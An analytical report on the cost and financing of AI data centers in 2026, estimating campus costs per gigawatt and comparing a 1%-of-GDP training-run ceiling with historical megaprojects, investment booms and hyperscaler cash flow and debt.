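*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper, puts the cost of a 200 MW AI training campus at $8.2 billion. This includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility, and $0.4 billion for substations and other power infrastructure. At the same cost per megawatt, a gigawatt costs $41 billion.

Some of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a campus draws 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, which leaves about 167 MW of the 200 MW as "IT power". That is enough for about 1,170 racks (cabinets) of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The racks cost about $4 million each, or $4.7 billion in all, and the rest of the computing system costs $0.9 billion, for a total of $5.6 billion. In the March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh got the same total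 with a cruder method, multiplying $40 million per megawatt by 70% of the campus's capacity. Because the total stayed the same when the method changed, it is best to treat $41 billion as a round number.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization estimates the size and cost of data centers from satellite images and permits, uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Van Nieuwerburgh's similar figure is per gigawatt of total power, so the table converts it to the IT basis.

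| Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Van Nieuwerburgh | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $33.6 billion | $26 billion |
| Facility, land and power infrastructure | $15.6 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $49.2 billion | $38 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's costs are about 30% higher in both rows. Per gigawatt of total power, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is $41 billion and Epoch AI's is about $30 billion. Part of the gap may come from Van Nieuwerburgh counting data storage as computing equipment, while Epoch AI lists only servers and networks. Epoch AI also applies one cost per watt to every data center, regardless of its chips or opening date, while Van Nieuwerburgh prices a recent type of rack.

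The apparent fall in Epoch AI's figure over the past year also comes from a change in the denominator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which is an even narrower measure than IT power. Epoch AI now assumes 1.14 watts of IT power for each watt of server power, so the 2025 figure is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

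The research firm Bernstein supports the higher estimate. In June 2026 it estimated that data centers cost $40.5 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, and $47.3 billion with the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bernstein also measures total power. Its Vera Rubin figure covers 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, plus $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment. The chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, was almost certainly repeating this estimate when he quoted $47 billion, because he gave the same number of racks at the same price, according to 董, in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元，每年电力成本13亿美元*.

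A Vera Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as many operations per second as a Blackwell rack, but it draws more power, so a gigawatt can supply fewer racks. Based on Bernstein's rack count for Vera Rubin and Van Nieuwerburgh's for the GB300, a gigawatt of the new racks has about twice the computing power and costs 17% more. Gigawatts are therefore a decent measure of a lab's spending but a poor measure of its computing power.

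### Why companies announce smaller numbers

Amazon put the cost of its campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, at $11 billion, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). The campus is the main site of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the cost at $39.3 billion for the 1,037 MW of IT power operating in October 2026.

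The likeliest explanation is that Amazon left out the chips. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt for construction alone, 1,037 MW would cost $12.4 billion, close to Amazon's number. (Amazon's plans go up to 2.2 GW, though, and $11 billion looks too low for that much construction.)

Cost estimates for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana show a similar discrepancy. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announces more than $50 billion for 5 GW of IT capacity, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected cost of more than $200 billion, or $40 billion per gigawatt. Both may be right, because the lower figure is near Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt for construction and the higher is near its cost for a complete data center.

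Epoch AI's estimates also have weaknesses. It estimates that New Carlisle cost a quarter more than OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, but has a fifth less computing power. This result comes from applying the same cost per watt to both campuses, though Amazon may well have paid less for New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips, which it designs itself, than Nvidia charges for chips that draw the same power.

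### The largest campuses of late 2026

The largest AI data center in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's IT power at 946 MW in August 2026 and its cost at $35.8 billion. By late November Epoch AI had raised its power estimate to 1,246 MW, which implies a cost of about $47 billion at the same cost per watt. Workers had started clearing the land only in February 2025.

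The Abilene campus, part of the Stargate program, is now complete. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of the campus's eight buildings began operating around the start of November, and that the campus cost $31.2 billion in total. Meta's Hyperion campus isn't running yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects a first phase of 1,632 MW at the start of 2028 and reports no concrete evidence that Meta will build all 5 GW at that site.

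The table includes one campus in Malaysia, whose economy is much smaller than that of the United States. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes this campus. The shares of GDP are based on $32.5 trillion for the United States and an assumed $450 billion to $500 billion for Malaysia.

| Campus | IT power | Estimated cost | Share of the host country's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | $47 billion | 0.15% |
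| New Carlisle (Project Rainier), Indiana | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | 0.12% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | 0.10% |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (first phase, 2028) | 1,632 MW | $61.8 billion | 0.19% |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | $17.9 billion | about 4% |

Using Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates would raise every figure by about 30%, putting Colossus 2 at 0.19% of GDP. The power estimates are also uncertain; Epoch AI reports that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. No plausible error would bring an American campus near 1% of GDP. If Meta builds all of Hyperion for $200 billion, the total would equal 0.6% of one year's GDP, spread over several years.

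The Malaysian campus, DayOne Nusajaya, cost a little over half as much as Abilene, but its share of Malaysia's GDP is about 40 times Abilene's share of US GDP. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a $37.9 billion campus in the United Arab Emirates by early 2028, which would be an even larger share, at 6% or 7% of the country's yearly GDP. Neither country is devoting that much of its own output to AI, because about two-thirds of a data center's cost is computing hardware, nearly all of it imported, and foreign companies can supply much of the money. If the ceiling depended on the host country's GDP, a lab could exceed it just by moving its servers from Texas to Malaysia. Cotra's ceiling uses US GDP, and DayOne Nusajaya cost less than 0.06% of that.

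### Buying a campus for one percent of GDP

Suppose that the full price of a campus counted as the cost of a run. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 1% of US GDP would buy:

*$325 billion ÷ $41 billion per GW ≈ 8 GW*

At Epoch AI's lower costs, a one percent training run would draw about 11 GW, which is New York City's peak demand. It would draw 7 GW at Bernstein's cost estimate for Vera Rubin.

A campus of 8 GW would have about five times the power of Colossus 2. The largest campus that Epoch AI expects from current construction is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $86 billion, or 0.26% of 2026 GDP. From Colossus 2 to Fairwater, the size of the largest campus would grow by about 50% a year. If that growth continued, a single campus would cost 1% of GDP, the level of the forecast's spending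 ceiling, in about 2032, though two sites are thin evidence for a trend.

### From the price of a campus to the cost of a run

Converting the price of a campus into the amortized cost of a run, which is what Cotra's model counts, takes four assumptions:

- The computing equipment, at $28 billion per gigawatt of total power, lasts four to five years. Using 4.5 years, that is $6.2 billion a year.
- The buildings and power infrastructure, at $13 billion, last 20 years, which adds $0.65 billion a year.
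- Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average that Epoch AI uses for American data centers. A gigawatt running all year costs $0.73 billion.
- The run lasts 100 days and uses the campus at full power.

The first three add up to $7.6 billion a year, so 100 days on one gigawatt cost about $2.1 billion. The size of a run at the ceiling follows:

*$325 billion ÷ $2.1 billion per GW ≈ 150 GW*

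If the run lasted a full year, it would need about 40 GW.

Building the 150 GW would cost more than $6 trillion, about a fifth of a year's GDP. A 100-day run therefore needs about $20 of hardware for each dollar the run costs, and a year-long run needs about $5.

The most important assumption is how long the chips last. Epoch AI estimates that owning and operating a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including maintenance, taxes and a return on the capital. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Bernstein's figures for Vera Rubin are $7.9 billion a year for depreciation, with everything written off over six years, and $1.3 billion for electricity, assuming a high price.

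| Costing | One gigawatt for a year | Power for a 100-day run at the ceiling | Power for a one-year run at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, four-year life | $8.4 billion | 140 GW | 39 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, five-year life | $7.0 billion | 170 GW | 47 GW |
| Epoch AI (IT power) | $8.5 billion | 140 GW | 38 GW |
| Epoch AI, three-year life (IT power) | $13 billion | 90 GW | 25 GW |
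| Epoch AI, seven-year life (IT power) | $7 billion | 170 GW | 46 GW |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin | $9.2 billion | 130 GW | 35 GW |

Cottier and colleagues found that renting chips at public prices costs about twice as much as owning them. A lab that rents would therefore reach the spending ceiling at about 75 GW instead of 150 GW.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would cost about $2.9 billion, and 100 days at Abilene about $1.9 billion. Cotra predicted a $1.8 billion run in 2026, which would take about two months on all of Colossus 2. More than one site therefore has enough hardware for the run she predicted. These figures don't show whether anyone has done such a run. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with its owner, and Epoch AI cautions that a whole data center need not be used for a single run.

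In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later could use computing power equal to 2.5 million H100s if the trend continued. With chips like those at Abilene, such a run would need about 2 GW of IT power and cost around $4.7 billion over 100 days. That is between 1% and 2% of the spending ceiling in the 2020 forecast.

### How much of the country's data centers one run would need

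Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will complete 183 GW of data centers in the US by 2032 and another 118 GW later. He estimates that investment from 2025 to 2032 will total $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. By his figures, that is a larger share of GDP than railroad investment took. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW account for $7.5 trillion of the total. The rest goes to projects that will open after 2032.

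A 100-day run at the ceiling would use 150 GW, more than four-fifths of the 183 GW. It would need over 50 campuses the size of Fairwater in Wisconsin, all working on one computation. Van Nieuwerburgh equates a steady 200 MW with the electricity use of 170,000 American households, so 150 GW would equal the use of about 128 million households, nearly every household in the country.

That comparison uses 2026 GDP. If GDP grows by 5% a year, the ceiling in 2032 will be about $436 billion. At today's cost per gigawatt, a 100-day run costing that much would need roughly 210 GW, more than the entire projected buildout.

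The 183 GW may also prove too high. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft had a similar figure of up to 200 GW, based on announced and planned projects. At the time, only 36 GW were under construction and about 50 GW were installed. Those numbers cover data centers of every kind. The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% interval 30% to 79%). If the other sites use similar chips, AI data centers worldwide have about 34 GW. A 100-day run at the ceiling would need about four times that much power.

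This makes the earliest dates from the cost trends hard to believe. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches 1% of GDP in 2030, two years before the projected 183 GW would be complete. A year-long run would be more feasible because it would need only about 50 GW at the GDP expected for 2030. But a dollar buys about 40% more computation each year, so a lab that uses its chips on one run for a year risks losing to a rival that starts later on better chips.

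Spreading the cost over the life of the hardware also assumes that someone will pay for the machines before and after the run. That is a safe assumption for a single campus in 2026, when Microsoft has more demand than capacity. For 150 GW, other users would have to cover about $6 trillion and do without most of the country's data centers for 100 days. If the lab couldn't find such users, it would have to charge the full price of the hardware to its one run and would reach the spending ceiling at 8 GW.

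## Historical comparisons: how much of GDP earlier projects and investment booms took

The spending ceiling that history suggests depends heavily on the kind of project one picks. Cotra based her ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, in which one government paid for one goal. Economists more often compare AI with railroads, highways or the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, in which many builders invested over many years. Apricitas wrote in early 2026 that the AI boom vastly exceeded the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which is true of the railroads as well.

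### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year, according to a report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009). The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion in total and Apollo cost $19.4 billion, in the prices of the time. The table divides these totals by US GDP in 1945 (about $228 billion) and 1966 (about $815 billion). The last row shows the AI megaproject that Cotra imagined when she set her spending ceiling.

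| Project | Duration | Peak year, share of GDP | Total cost, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 years | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | 14 years | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Cotra's AI megaproject | 5 years | 1% | 5% |

Apollo's annual spending peaked at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's, but Apollo lasted almost three times as long, so its total cost was more than twice as large relative to the economy. Apollo's most expensive year accounted for 15% of its total cost, compared with about 40% for the Manhattan Project.

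Both totals are lower than the 1.7% and 3.6% that Cotra used. Part of the gap for Apollo may come from how the program is defined. Stine mentions another NASA estimate of $25.4 billion, or 3.1% of GDP, but NASA gave no breakdown of it. By the lower figures, Cotra's megaproject would take twice the share of GDP that Apollo took and five times the share that the Manhattan Project took. She deliberately exceeded these precedents. If she had matched them and kept her factor of five between a project and its final run, her ceiling would have been 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP, or roughly $60 billion to $155 billion in 2026.

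The precedents are arguably also too low, because they show only what the two projects cost, and the government might have paid much more. An early estimate put the Manhattan Project at about $148 million through 1944. The final cost was fifteen times that, and congressional leaders kept approving the money while knowing almost nothing about the project. Even at its peak, the project took only 1% of federal spending. A government at war would very probably have paid twice as much for the bomb.

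Total federal research spending is a useful check on how much a government might spend. It peaked at 2% of GDP in the 1960s and is 0.6% today, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Cotra's megaproject, at 1% of GDP a year, would therefore take a larger share of GDP than all federal research does now, but only half the share it took at its peak.

### How large a run such a project could pay for

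Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out for Epoch AI what the US could train if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent as much on AI, relative to GDP, as it once spent on space. They concluded that the project could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Their simplest calculation makes these assumptions:

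- The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
- Chips start at the H100's price-performance, 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar, and improve by 30% a year.
- All the chips work on one run for 100 days at 40% utilization, using less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed.

This gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The chips would draw 7.4 GW. They think the government could find that much power, because companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027.

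The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the peak share that Berg and Ho give for all of NASA. Apollo alone peaked at 0.4%, on Stine's figures. A project funded at that rate, which was also the Manhattan Project's peak, would have $122 billion a year and could do a training run about half as large as one funded at $244 billion.

Three years at $244 billion add up to $732 billion, or 2.4% of one year's GDP, which matches Apollo's total. But the run would cost much less by Cotra's measure. If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses up 7% of their life, so its amortized cost is about $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP. A government that spent as much on AI as it did on Apollo would therefore reach only about a sixth of the ceiling with one run, unless it counted the whole purchase as the cost of that run.

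Berg and Ho leave out several obstacles. Such large purchases would push up the price of chips, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Labs also do smaller training runs before a huge one, and extra money can't easily shorten that process. But the budget no longer looks extraordinary, since the hyperscalers are investing more than three times as much in 2026. A national project would mainly pool existing chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, even without extra spending.

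### Railroads, highways, telecoms and housing

Investment booms have taken larger shares of GDP than either government project. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the data center buildout will average 3.63% of US GDP a year, and ranks it above the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecoms booms.

| Boom | Average share of GDP | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% | nearly 6% |
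| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | – |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | – |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 1.2% (2000) |
| Housing, to 2005 | – | 6.6% (2005) |
| AI and other data centers, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% | – |

The averages are all Van Nieuwerburgh's. The railroad and telecom averages are his revised figures, as given in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and the electrification and highway averages come from his March draft. The railroad peak comes from the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, whose article Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. Fox used data that the economist Melville Ulmer compiled in 1960. The telecom and housing peaks come from Slok, of Apollo Global Management.

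The telecoms figures are only approximate. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft had an average of 0.8% of GDP for the same years. A boom that collapsed is unlikely to have averaged 1.10% over eight years if it never rose above 1.2%, so Van Nieuwerburgh and Slok probably count different kinds of equipment.

According to Goldman Sachs, investment in earlier general-purpose technologies (those that many industries adopt, such as electricity) peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Its forecast for American AI investment in 2028, 2.8% of GDP, is in the lower half of that range. Railroad investment exceeded the range in Ulmer's data, and telecom investment fell below it in Slok's. A wider measure of the dot-com boom, all business investment in software and information processing equipment, reached 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, according to Fox.

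### How firm the comparison with railroads is

Van Nieuwerburgh adds up the expected cost of buildings, power equipment and computing hardware, $10.3 trillion over eight years, and divides it by GDP over the same period. His March draft used the same method with a total of $8.2 trillion, which came to 2.8% of GDP. The later total is higher mainly because it includes work before 2033 on data centers that will open afterwards. He leaves out 227 GW, over 40% of the planned capacity, because he assumes builders will never complete it.

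Still, 3.63% is a forecast, unlike the railroad figure. Goldman forecasts that US spending will rise only from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. If that is right and 2025 was no higher than 2026, spending would have to average about 5% of GDP from 2029 to 2032 for the eight-year average to reach 3.63%. The two forecasts are somewhat closer than this suggests, because Van Nieuwerburgh also counts power infrastructure and ordinary data centers.

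The periods also differ in length. The 2.24% figure is a twenty-year average that includes the slumps between railroad booms, so the eight years around the railroad peak would give a higher figure. In Ulmer's data, the railroad peak was about twice Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier 2.8% projection. By that measure, Columbia Business School, where he teaches, was wrong to describe the projection as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak".

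The most serious difference between the percentages is what they include. Van Nieuwerburgh said in an interview that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad estimate may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI estimate includes chips, which use the infrastructure as locomotives use track. Without the computing equipment, the AI buildout would average less than 1.2% of GDP, about half the railroad figure.

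### Who paid, what they bought and how it ended

Railroads are the closest match for the AI industry's investment, because many companies built them in the hope of profit. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, calls the 1870s the last time private investment in a transformative new infrastructure technology reached 2% to 3% of GDP. But the journalist Derek Thompson points out that the transcontinental lines had government loans and land grants from the start, whereas rich companies are paying for most of the AI buildout.

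The interstate highways are weaker evidence of what companies will invest, since governments paid for them. Housing is weaker evidence still, because Americans build houses every year even without a boom. Housing investment was already about 4.4% of GDP in the mid-1990s, and the boom raised it by only 2.2 points, to 6.6%.

Private investors could also put a larger share of GDP into AI than they put into railroads. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that electric utilities sold power at regulated rates and couldn't claim a share of what factories gained from it. Regulation eventually limited railroads in a similar way. An AI company that expects to keep more of the gains has a reason to invest more.

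AI hardware wears out much faster than railroad track. Fox observes that people still use fiber-optic cable from the late 1990s and some railroad infrastructure from 1873, and he doubts that a 2025 Nvidia chip will be much use in ten years. This affects how long spending can stay at a high share of GDP. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment for 183 GW of data centers costs about $5.1 trillion. If it lasts four and a half years, replacing it would cost $1.1 trillion a year, or about 2.6% of GDP in 2032. That replacement spending alone would exceed the railroads' average share of GDP.

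None of these episodes leveled off at its peak. Railroad investment fell to 0.3% of GDP in the depression after 1893, and several earlier busts had also begun with the railroads. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP at the start of 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008, during a severe recession. Telecom investment had risen much less, and the recession that followed was mild. Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo also dropped quickly after its peak, because the government had achieved its goals. In Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run stays at 1% of GDP once it reaches that level, but the historical record gives better support for a peak of a few years than for a permanent plateau.

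AI investment is also rising faster than earlier booms did. In a Vanguard chart, it has gained about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in three to four years, while railroads and telecoms took about five years to gain 1.2 or 1.3. Slok calculates that hyperscaler capex will add 0.85 points a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing at its fastest. He warns that this spending could fall just as quickly.

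### One ceiling for a run, another for the industry

Government projects are a better precedent for a training run than investment booms, because a run also has one buyer and one goal. These projects suggest a ceiling of 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP. The 1% figure also depends on Cotra's judgment that transformative AI would be worth more than the bomb or the Moon landing. The match is imperfect because companies have paid for the largest runs so far, and they have to earn their money back. They also keep the chips, which makes a large run easier to justify than a single-use rocket.

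The railroads and other private booms are the better guide to the industry's total investment. Goldman's range would give a 2026 ceiling of $650 billion to $1.6 trillion, and the railroad peak would give one near $1.9 trillion. American AI investment, at 1.8% of GDP, is just below the bottom of Goldman's range.

If the industry's investment reached 5% of GDP, a single company might be able to pay for a training run at Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP. Amazon accounts for about 28% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026. A company with that share would invest 1.4% of GDP a year, and the run would cost the equivalent of about 70% of its annual budget. If the industry's investment peaked at 2% of GDP, the same company would invest less than 0.6% of GDP a year, so the run would cost more than its whole annual budget.

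## Corporate finance: whether cash flow or GDP share limits spending first

A company's spending is limited more directly by the money it can raise than by GDP. It can spend its operating cash flow, which is the cash its business brings in during a year before it pays for capital expenditure, plus its savings and whatever lenders and shareholders will give it. In 2026 the hyperscalers' capital expenditure overtook their combined operating cash flow, which by then was roughly 2.3% of US GDP.

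A share of GDP is only a rough substitute for these limits. An industry's cash can easily grow faster than the economy for a few years if the industry takes business from others or raises its profit margins, but it can't do so for several decades, because customers pay out of their incomes.

In 2026, one percent of US GDP was $325 billion, nearly twice Amazon's yearly operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and about ten times Oracle's $32 billion. A single company would therefore use up its own cash long before its spending reached Cotra's ceiling, and would have to raise the rest from investors.

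### Operating cash flow from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI fitted growth curves to figures from the five hyperscalers' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and cash capex, which leaves out finance leases, by about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

If capex and cash flow meet then, capex was about 70% of cash flow in mid-2025. At that ratio, Vanguard's capex total of $416 billion for 2025 implies a cash flow of about $600 billion. Applying growth of 23% a year to that figure gives estimates for the other years.

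| Year | Operating cash flow (estimate) | Share of US GDP | Capex as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $400 billion | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2024 | $490 billion | 1.7% | 49% |
| 2025 | $600 billion | 1.9% | 69% |
| 2026 | $740 billion | 2.3% | 105% |

The estimate for any single year could be off by 5% or 10%, because real cash flow doesn't follow a smooth curve. Analysts' forecasts are a useful check. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra) reports that the five companies' yearly cash flow should rise by about $340 billion from 2025 to 2027, to $940 billion. Morgan Stanley expects about $1 trillion, according to *AI“资本局”* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the bank's research.

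Van Nieuwerburgh also projects that the five companies will spend more than $800 billion on capex in 2026, exceeding their operating cash flow for the first time. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that Arete, a London research firm, expects capex to take nearly all of the cash flow that year.

Arete and Van Nieuwerburgh cover different companies. Arete leaves out Oracle, whose capex exceeded its cash flow by $24 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, about two-thirds of the $37 billion gap in the table. Van Nieuwerburgh's total may also include finance leases, which take little cash at signing. Later forecasts support Van Nieuwerburgh's view. After the October results, analysts expected the five companies' capex to exceed their cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍*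 (2026), a Chinese report on S&P Global Market Intelligence research.

Arete is more pessimistic about the following years. It expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate. That total is surprisingly low, since the companies' guidance for 2026 and analysts' forecasts for 2027 already add up to about that much. Arete may be counting a narrower kind of spending. If so, the share of investment covered by cash, two-thirds, is more useful than the total. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1 trillion of cash flow and more than $1.2 trillion of capex for 2027, so cash would cover a little over 80%.

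The companies are reaching the limit, where capex exceeds cash flow, at different times. On Epoch AI's curves, Oracle had crossed it by the spring of 2026 and Amazon was crossing it then. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year later. By Morgan Stanley's count, however, Alphabet had already crossed it in the second quarter of 2026. Meta had $784 million left after capex in that quarter, 91% less than a year earlier, according to CFO Dive.

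All five companies were still profitable, according to Epoch AI's figures. If a company buys $60 billion of servers that last six years, its cash falls by $60 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Profit can also include gains that don't provide cash for servers. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

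### How a company spends more than its cash flow

To fund capital spending, a company can start by keeping money it would otherwise have paid to shareholders. Alphabet used to spend more than $60 billion a year buying back its own shares, and by 2026 it had cut that to zero. It then sold new shares in June 2026, in a sale that FactSet (2026) puts at $84.75 billion, although about $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. In October, Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

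Bonds are the simplest form of borrowing. The company owes the money directly, records the debt on its balance sheet, and backs repayment with its whole business. The five hyperscalers issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that they had raised another $255 billion in debt and equity combined by June 2026.

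FactSet finds that new debt rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to June 2026. By then, the five companies owed about $700 billion. Four of them each owed roughly one year's earnings or less, before interest, taxes and depreciation. Oracle owed far more relative to its earnings, and in July S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade.

When a hyperscaler leases a data center, a developer borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to the hyperscaler for 10 or 20 years. Lenders accept this because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating. The hyperscaler avoids the upfront cost, and it doesn't have to record the lease as a debt until the lease begins.

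Morgan Stanley counts $1.1 trillion of leases that the hyperscalers and Nvidia have signed but that haven't started. Microsoft has the most, at $329 billion. The bank also counts $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments by the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. With guarantees and other support, the total comes to $3.1 trillion, or more than 9% of one year's US GDP. Some of these payments will be recorded as capex when the equipment arrives, so adding the full total to the capex forecasts would count them twice.

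Lease accounting can also change a company's capex without changing what it builds. In the summer of 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Many of its finance leases then became operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. This change may explain some of the fall in its 2026 capex guidance.

In a joint venture, the hyperscaler co-owns the data center with an investor. The partners usually put the project into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up only to hold one asset and its debt. If the project fails, lenders can claim the SPV's assets but not its owners' other property, unless the owners have given guarantees.

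Much of the money for SPVs comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that private credit will supply about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion cost of hyperscalers' added computing from 2025 to 2028. An analysis published by Chicago Booth estimates private credit's contribution at about $200 billion and describes the market as hard to measure.

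### Meta's Hyperion deal

Meta combined most of these methods to pay for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh's draft describes a first development of about 2 GW costing around $30 billion:

1. Meta began the project as sole owner, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the price as about $2.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* gives about $3 billion, and reports that Meta kept 20% in return for $1.3 billion it had already spent.
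2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the project's cost.
3. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus from 2029 under five consecutive four-year leases. The rent pays the interest and repays the debt by 2049.
4. Meta may leave at the end of any four-year lease. The campus then goes up for sale, and if it sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

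Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum is $25 billion (an invented figure), and the campus sells for $10 billion. Meta would have to pay the $15 billion difference. The guarantee is meant to repay the bondholders, so Blue Owl could still lose its investment.

| Party | What it owns or owes | When it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl | Owns 80% of the venture | The campus is worth little more than its debt |
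| Meta | Owns 20%; owes rent, and the guarantee if it leaves | It no longer needs the campus, or the campus sells below the minimum |
| Beignet | Owes the $27 billion | Its owners' stakes lose value first |
| Bondholders | Are owed the $27 billion | Meta can't pay and the campus sells for less than the debt |

Meta also bears much of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post on the deal by the investor findvalue23, Meta has to pay full rent even if the builders finish late, in return for credits it receives gradually. It also covers cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget.

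Most of the debt is therefore economically Meta's, because Meta will either renew the leases or owe money under the guarantee. Accounting rules still let it leave both off its balance sheet. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid to borrow directly, and the difference adds over $5 billion in interest during the life of the debt. In return, Meta protects its credit rating and a share price that values it more like a software company than a builder of infrastructure.

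The $30 billion works out to $15 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for buildings and power alone. Filling 2 GW with chips would cost another $56 billion at his prices. So even this deal, which is 90% debt-financed, probably covers only about a third of the cost of a complete campus. Meta will have to pay for the chips out of its cash flow or find another lender.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

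On November 5, 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq closed more than 10% below its October peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers.

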